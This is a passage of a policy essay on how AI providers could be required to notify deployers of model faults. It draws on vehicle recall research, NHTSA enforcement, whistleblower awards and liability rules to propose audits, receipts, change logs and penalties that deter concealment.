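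FLARE-AI also avoids duplicate forms by letting a person reporting a flaw fill in one form and send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. It doesn't store reports by default, which avoids creating a central collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal. It would work well for a deployer that suspects the same fault in two companies' models. However, it doesn't send warnings down to deployers, and Longpre and colleagues leave for future work flaws that spread through fine-tuning or API connections.

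The two approaches work best together. The provider should send the notice directly to customers, because that is faster, and copy it to a clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would publish a searchable version with customers' identities removed and look for similar reports about other models. If the provider sent nothing, the clearinghouse could publish a warning itself.

### How much the choices matter

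The table applies different rules to the same hypothetical fault. The last column gives the expected number of harms before the first notice goes out:

| Rule | First notice | Deployers told | Earlier harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two confirmed reports, with the reseller passing on reports and notices | 12 March | 400 | 33 |
| The same, but the reseller need not forward notices | 12 March | 280 | 33 |
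| The same as the first, but the reseller need not forward reports, and the next direct report arrives on 16 March | 17 March | 400 | 49 |
| Confirmed fault only | 18 March | 400 | 53 |
| Confirmed fault, but only customers who reported harm | 18 March | 1 | 53 |
| Monthly complaint count only | 1 April at the earliest | 400 | 99 |

The last row assumes that nobody investigates the individual reports, so the fault continues all month. Even then, the count has only slightly more than a 50% chance of triggering the alarm.

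Sending the alert on suspicion instead of waiting for confirmation gets it out six days earlier. About 20 people come to harm in those six days, but the earlier alert wouldn't save all of them, because some deployers would ignore it and others would take days to act. It would also mean that 400 businesses have to start checking summaries by hand before anyone is sure there is a fault. That seems justified for a clinic but less clearly so for a call centre, which is another reason to describe the symptom and let each deployer decide how to respond.

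A notice rule that covered only direct customers would leave out the reseller's customers, including the clinic whose report started the investigation. These customers are 30% of the deployers but would suffer about 10 of the 24 harms expected after 12 March, because the reseller takes four days longer to fix the fault.

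## How could anyone tell whether a provider had disclosed everything?

A duty to notify customers works only if the provider honestly logs the problems it hears about and sends a notice when the evidence warrants one. The provider has good reasons to do neither, because a notice to 400 deployers can quickly lead to lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price, while staying silent does the provider no harm unless somebody finds out.

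### What companies gain by waiting

Investors seem to punish a carmaker less for a recall if a competitor has just announced one. *Hiding in the Herd*, by Kaitlin Wowak and colleagues, analysed 3,117 car recalls over 48 years and found that 73% came in clusters. Clusters formed after a 16-day gap in announcements and lasted 34 days on average, with 7.6 more recalls following the first. The share-price penalty for the first recall in a cluster was up to 67% larger than for later ones. If a later recall took $150 million off a company's value, going first could cost it $250 million, so it might save $100 million by waiting a few weeks for a competitor to go first. The penalty for going first also grew with the time since the last cluster, which gave companies more reason to keep waiting.

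Roddel (2021), in the University of Notre Dame's announcement of the research, *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, says that companies time their recalls this way "consciously or unconsciously". But clusters can have more innocent causes. Several manufacturers issued recalls at about the same time because of Takata's inflators, and a company may check its own cars more carefully after a competitor's recall.

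Companies don't always benefit from delaying a recall, either. *Recall Campaign Timing* (Kumar, Steven and Guntuka, 2025), a study of recalls from 2010 to 2015, found that companies gained by recalling after their competitors, but gained less and less from further delay. It also found that recalling first had sales advantages, and that taking a long time to resolve a recall hurt the company.

A company that expects to delay a recall also has less reason to look for the defect. *Before It’s Too Late* models this decision mathematically and reports supporting evidence from the car industry. In the model, companies consider delaying when they notice a defect early, when publicity would hurt sales more, and when the product earns a lot relative to the cost of a recall. These companies investigate less, especially when the defect is more likely to lead to a recall. An AI provider could likewise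 skip the test that would confirm a fault.

A company's distance from the customer may also affect how long it takes to recall a faulty product. A study of the US toy industry, summarised in strategy+business, covered 528 recalls by 216 firms between 1993 and 2008. The time from first sale to recall was longer for design flaws than for manufacturing defects, and longer for companies further from the end customer, according to Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang (2020), in *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects*. A model provider may be several contracts away from the patient whose notes are wrong.

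Cho and colleagues' own work raises a serious objection to early notices. They model a manufacturer that receives an unreliable private signal of a defect and decides whether to tell the regulator. The US regulator announces its investigations, while the UK regulator doesn't. Under either policy, the manufacturer has an incentive to hide a defect that probably exists but would do only moderate harm. Under the US policy, it also has an incentive to hide a defect that could do significant harm and has a moderate chance of existing, because the announcement would cut sales immediately and the suspicion might turn out to be wrong.

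A provisional alert to every customer is even more direct than an announcement on a regulator's website, so it could have the same effect. Cho and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a confidential investigation when the possible harm is significant. For AI, that would keep the news from the clinics that most need it. In their model, an announcement helps mainly by reducing sales of a possibly defective product, whereas a clinic that already has the AI model can start checking its summaries. They note that most of the recent high-profile cover-ups came to light in the United States, but this is weak evidence because undiscovered cover-ups can't be counted. They also suggest labelling each announcement by how likely the defect is, which would suit AI notices well.

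A regulator can at least measure delay. *The Recall Decision Exposed* (Astvansh, 2022) describes a data set of 2,120 recalls by 27 manufacturers from 2009 to 2018, including how long each manufacturer took to decide on a recall after becoming aware of the defect. Researchers had to extract these times from written disclosures, and a senior NHTSA official told them that the agency didn't have the data in a form it could analyse. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by asking for the dates in separate fields. It would still be relying on the provider's word for the date of awareness unless somebody checked it.

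### Checking the log against other records

The simplest check compares deployers' records with the provider's. The provider's system would issue a numbered receipt for each report a deployer sends, and an auditor would look for those numbers in the provider's log. If deployers hold receipts for 200 reports and the log contains only 150 of them, 25% are missing.

The auditor doesn't need all 200 receipts to discover a gap this large. A random ten would include at least one receipt for a missing report about 95% of the time. But if the provider had removed only the four most damaging reports, a random ten would include one of them only about 19% of the time, so the auditor should match every report of a death or injury and sample the rest.

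A missing report isn't proof of concealment, since the cause may be a software error, the explanation Honda gave for some of its missing claims. A perfect match between the receipts and the log wouldn't reveal harms that no deployer reported. If 200 clinics each overlooked a wrong summary, the log would show no gap because there would be no receipts to compare with it.

A provider's incident log contains only what its staff chose to put there, so an auditor should also examine the raw support tickets and decide independently which ones describe a fault. This could catch a complaint about invented drug doses that someone had filed under "reduced consistency". Random sampling alone would miss most rare faults. If one ticket in 1,000 concerns the fault, a sample of 500 has only a 39% chance of including one. It would be better to search all the tickets, probably with a language model, and then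 check a random sample for complaints the search had missed. Neither method would find complaints that staff discussed only by telephone.

Someone also has to check that disclosures are complete. NHTSA never used its inspection powers to verify early warning reports, Honda faced outside audits only after admitting its omissions, and Illinois won't require annual audits until 2028.

Inspectors could submit test complaints to check whether a provider records them properly. An inspector with an ordinary customer account would send a real request, complain about the answer, and check whether the complaint appeared in the provider's log on time and in the right category. The provider might rightly conclude that the answer was fine, but it should still log the complaint. Twenty successful tests would be weak evidence, because a provider that lost 14% of its reports would pass all 20 about 5% of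 the time. A provider that lost about 5% of its reports would have roughly the same chance of passing 60 tests. The tests would be good at detecting a broken system, such as the program that couldn't read GM's .docx files, but worse at detecting staff who hide only dangerous reports, unless some of the test complaints looked dangerous.

A change log would help auditors find fixes that a provider never announced. The provider's deployment software would automatically record every change to the model, its instructions and its serving software, with the time and the reason. An auditor could then pick changes that had no notice and run the old and new versions on the same inputs. If the old version drops a "not" once in 10,000 summaries and the new one almost never does, the provider would need to explain why it sent no notice. The provider would have to pay to keep old versions available, including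 the serving software. The comparison also can't show whether anyone knew about the error or whether an unrelated improvement removed it.

Finally, a named officer could sign a statement each quarter that the log is complete and that the heads of support, engineering and legal have confirmed this for their departments. Although signing wouldn't uncover missing reports, it would make it harder for a company to argue later, as GM could about the early years of the ignition-switch defect, that the knowledge was scattered and nobody was responsible for putting it together.

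The penalty for signing a false disclosure has to be large enough to deter it. US vehicle law has a specific civil penalty for knowingly submitting false information after certifying it as accurate. According to eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*, the maximum in August 2026 was $1,364,624 for a related series of violations, about 1% of the maximum for ordinary reporting violations. Prosecutors can still bring criminal charges, as they did against Cruise.

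### When a penalty costs less than a recall

The cap of about $139 million also applies to a manufacturer that fails to recall defective vehicles. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per vehicle, so it reaches the cap at 5,000 vehicles and is no higher for hiding a defect in 500,000.

In July 2025 Ford recalled 694,271 SUVs because a fuel injector might crack and cause a fire. Insurance Journal's *Ford Recalls Over 694,000 SUVs After Year-Long Fuel Leak Probe* (2025) reports that Ford expected the recall to cost about $570 million, although only an estimated 0.3% of the vehicles had the defect. That is about $270,000 for each defective vehicle.

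Ford did recall these vehicles, but the figures show what a less honest manufacturer might calculate. Let L be the cost of disclosing now, F the penalty for hiding the defect, and p the chance that somebody discovers it. If discovery means paying both L and F, hiding is cheaper on average when:

p × (L + F) < L, or p < L ÷ (L + F)

With L at $570 million and F at $139 million, hiding the defect is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is above 80%. A penalty of $570 million would lower that threshold to 50%. Without any cap, the penalty would be absurd, since $27,874 for each of Ford's 694,271 vehicles is more than $19 billion. A cap that rises with revenue would be more sensible.

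The formula leaves out lawsuits and criminal cases, which can cost far more than the civil penalty, as they did for GM and Takata. But a company may expect to settle the lawsuits, and prosecutors take up few cases.

An AI provider can usually correct a hosted model cheaply, so a smaller penalty might be enough to deter it from hiding a fault. Suppose each of the 400 deployers pays $100,000 a year and a notice drives away 5% of them, which costs the provider $2 million. If discovery would bring a $10 million penalty on top of that loss, hiding the fault is cheaper only when the chance of discovery is below 17%. Receipts and test reports could plausibly raise the chance above that. If the notice would also bring $50 million in damages claims, the threshold rises to 84%, and the same penalty would do little to deter hiding the fault.

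### What Ford's outside overseer was for

NHTSA's settlements can require more than fines. In November 2024 Ford agreed to a $165 million penalty for recalling cars with defective rear-view cameras too late and giving NHTSA incomplete or inaccurate information about recalls. It was the second-largest penalty in the agency's history, after Takata's, but NHTSA required only $65 million upfront. Ford had to spend another $45 million on improvements. NHTSA deferred the remaining $55 million until it decided whether Ford had met its obligations, according to Transport Topics' *Ford Hit With $165 Million Penalty on Recall Failure*.

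NHTSA's order for Ford runs for three years, and the agency can extend it for a fourth. An independent third party assesses whether Ford is complying. Ford also has to give NHTSA lists of the safety issues it is evaluating, build a system that traces components to individual vehicles, and review every recall from the previous three years to check that it covered enough vehicles.

Kelley Blue Book's *Dubious Record* (2025) reports that an audit of old recalls, carried out under the order, found a flaw in the system Ford used to install software repairs. The system could record a successful update when the installation had failed, and dealers had returned some cars to their owners as repaired when they weren't. Ford said the vast majority of the repairs had worked, but it had to repeat parts of dozens of recalls. It issued 152 recalls in 2025, almost double GM's previous record of 77, and about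 40 were reissues of this kind, according to Noble's *Ford had a record-breaking recall year*.

The audit found failures that completion rates couldn't have revealed, because those cars were wrongly recorded as remedied. Auditors of an AI provider should likewise test whether a corrected model is answering customers' requests, rather than rely on a dashboard that shows it is.

Ford's recall count is harder to interpret as a measure of safety. Ford's chief operating officer, Galhotra (2025), wrote in *Ford Update on Quality and Recalls* that the increase in recalls reflected a strategy of finding and fixing problems quickly. That is partly fair, but Kelley Blue Book points out that Ford would have broken the record even without the failed software repairs. Dealership Guy (2026) reported that the company was still under independent oversight in 2026 and on course for another record. A regulator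 that imposes an audit on an AI provider should expect the number of disclosed faults to rise, and shouldn't treat the rise alone as a reason for a new penalty.

### Paying employees to report

Some facts are known only to a few employees, or were recorded only in a test result that somebody has deleted. An employee is then the most likely source, but may lose their job or career by speaking.

In 2015 Congress created a programme that pays vehicle whistleblowers. NHTSA made the first award in November 2021, giving more than $24 million to someone who had informed on Hyundai and its sister company Kia. Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021) identifies the recipient as Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer. Kim's lawyers said the evidence showed that the companies were hiding a design flaw that made engines seize and catch fire. NHTSA had concluded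 in its 2020 settlements that the two companies recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and reported inaccurately on the defects.

Whistleblowers can receive between 10% and 30% of the money the government collects if the sanctions exceed $1 million. Kim received the maximum, 30% of the $81 million the government had collected in cash from Hyundai and Kia. Their combined penalties were $210 million, and an award based on that full amount could have reached $63 million. An AI law that relied on small fines, or replaced fines with promises to improve, would give employees very little reason to risk reporting a problem.

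NHTSA took until December 2024 to publish detailed rules for its whistleblower program, although it could make awards without them. The new administration then delayed enforcing the rules until 20 March 2025 so that its appointees could review them (Foley & Lardner, *NHTSA Adopts Final Rule to Formalize its Whistleblower Program*, 2025). According to NHTSA, current and former employees and contractors of manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships can all qualify for an award. Their information must be original and lead to a successful resolution (Covington, 2024).

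Including suppliers would matter for AI because people at a cloud reseller or a company that handles support tickets may see a pattern that the provider has not disclosed. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto argues that employees who report credible dangers to a government hub need protection from retaliation. Robusto also cites concerns that leading AI companies were preventing current and former staff from speaking about safety. A law could make contract terms that forbid such reports unenforceable, at no cost to the government.

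Rewards also have drawbacks. An employee might wait for a small problem to become a large one with a larger penalty, or report a rumour to the regulator before asking a colleague who could explain it. Counting prompt internal reports towards the reward would reduce both problems.

### Should a notice count against the provider in court?

Liability gives providers a reason to prevent harm, but it can also discourage them from looking for it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the threat of lawsuits can be expected to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks that society largely relies on them to find. A law could respond in three ways:

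| Legal rule | Provider's likely behaviour | Injured person's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity for faults the provider discloses | Discloses readily, but has less reason to prevent faults | Lost, perhaps even for harm before the notice |
| Nobody can use the notice as proof of fault | Discloses more readily, though still worried about attracting claims | Survives, but needs other evidence |
| No protection | Waits for certainty and words the notice vaguely | Survives, with the notice as evidence if there is one |

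Giving providers immunity for weaknesses they disclose would be too hard on injured people. A patient who took the wrong drug would have to bear the loss because the provider had been honest with somebody else. Immunity could also tempt providers to disclose every conceivable weakness in case one of them hurt someone.

If notices can be used as evidence in court, they give an injured person the best evidence. But the provider may then avoid sending one, and the person may never learn that there is a case. A patient with a reversed instruction in a medical record has no way of knowing that a model caused it, or that the same thing happened at other clinics. Even a notice that can't be used as evidence gives the patient a reason to ask for the logs.

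Limiting the use of notices as evidence is therefore the best compromise. US federal courts already have a similar rule for repairs. Someone injured on a broken step generally can't use the owner's later repair to prove negligence, although the repair can be evidence for other purposes. As with deployers' reports, the protection shouldn't cover the underlying facts, which here include logs, test results and the date when staff first suspected a fault. Providers that miss the deadline should lose the protection, which would give their lawyers a reason to recommend sending notices promptly.

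Providers would also gain less by hiding their internal records if injured people could get to a jury without them. Ramakrishnan proposes that a court let a case go to a jury, without further evidence of carelessness, when a model clearly fails to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect.

### When a deployer ignores the notice

A clinic had no particular reason to suspect that its summaries were losing the word "not" until it learned the symptom and what to check from the alert of 12 March. If it then does nothing and another patient takes the wrong drug on 25 March, a court could reasonably hold it partly responsible, because the clinic could have foreseen the harm and easily prevented it.

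That puts useful pressure on deployers, but a provider could abuse it. A notice that "outputs may contain errors and users should verify them" would take almost no effort to send, and the provider could cite it after every accident. Responsibility should shift to the deployer only if the notice names the fault, the affected versions and a practical precaution, and only after the deployer has had time to act. The provider should also have to show that the notice reached the deployer's named contact.

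Even a good notice shouldn't free the provider of all responsibility. Deployers can't be held responsible for the 33 harms expected before the notice went out, and the provider still supplied the faulty model afterwards. Many US states let a jury divide responsibility by percentage, which would suit a case where the provider caused the error and the clinic ignored the warning. A small clinic with no technical staff might fairly receive a smaller share than a hospital group would.

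Some deployers might avoid acknowledging notices, since an acknowledgement proves that they knew. The law should treat delivery to the named contact as sufficient notice, so that deployers gain nothing by leaving the message unopened.

### Who would do the checking, and who would pay

Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or credibly neutral outside experts to check that developers investigate their models' risks. There are four main candidates for checking customer notices.

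A specialist AI regulator could compare reports from clinics, law firms and banks that use the same model. It would need engineers who can read a change log and far more funding than Colorado has provided, which covers two days a week of work. Existing regulators of medicine or banking can already recognize dangerous errors in their fields and have power over deployers. But each would see only the errors in its own field, much as each deployer sees only its own.

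Private auditors can supply technical skill quickly, but an auditor hired by the provider may want to be hired again. The regulator should therefore choose the auditor, and the provider should pay.

Contracts could give a deployer the right to timely notice, numbered receipts and compensation if the provider breaks its promise. Small deployers can't negotiate such terms, but a statute could put those terms into every supply contract. However, a deployer can't sue over a notice it doesn't know it should have received, so it could use these rights against concealment only after someone else had discovered it.

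The most practical arrangement is probably for a specialist regulator to match reports and choose the auditors, while medical, banking and other regulators make sure that deployers act on notices. Deployers would recover their losses through contract claims.

Some of these measures would be expensive for small providers. A $200,000 audit would cost 10% of annual revenue for a provider with $2 million in sales, but only 0.01% for one with $2 billion. The basic notice is much cheaper, and a provider with 20 customers can phone them all in a day. Receipts and change logs mostly require software, which a regulator could supply for free, and the regulator can pay for its own test reports.

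Every provider should have to send notices and keep records, but only those above a threshold should need annual audits. The threshold should depend on how many people are exposed and how serious the use is. A small provider that supplies something dangerous should get a grant towards the audit. Below the threshold, the regulator could still order an audit if receipts don't match the log or an employee reports concealment.
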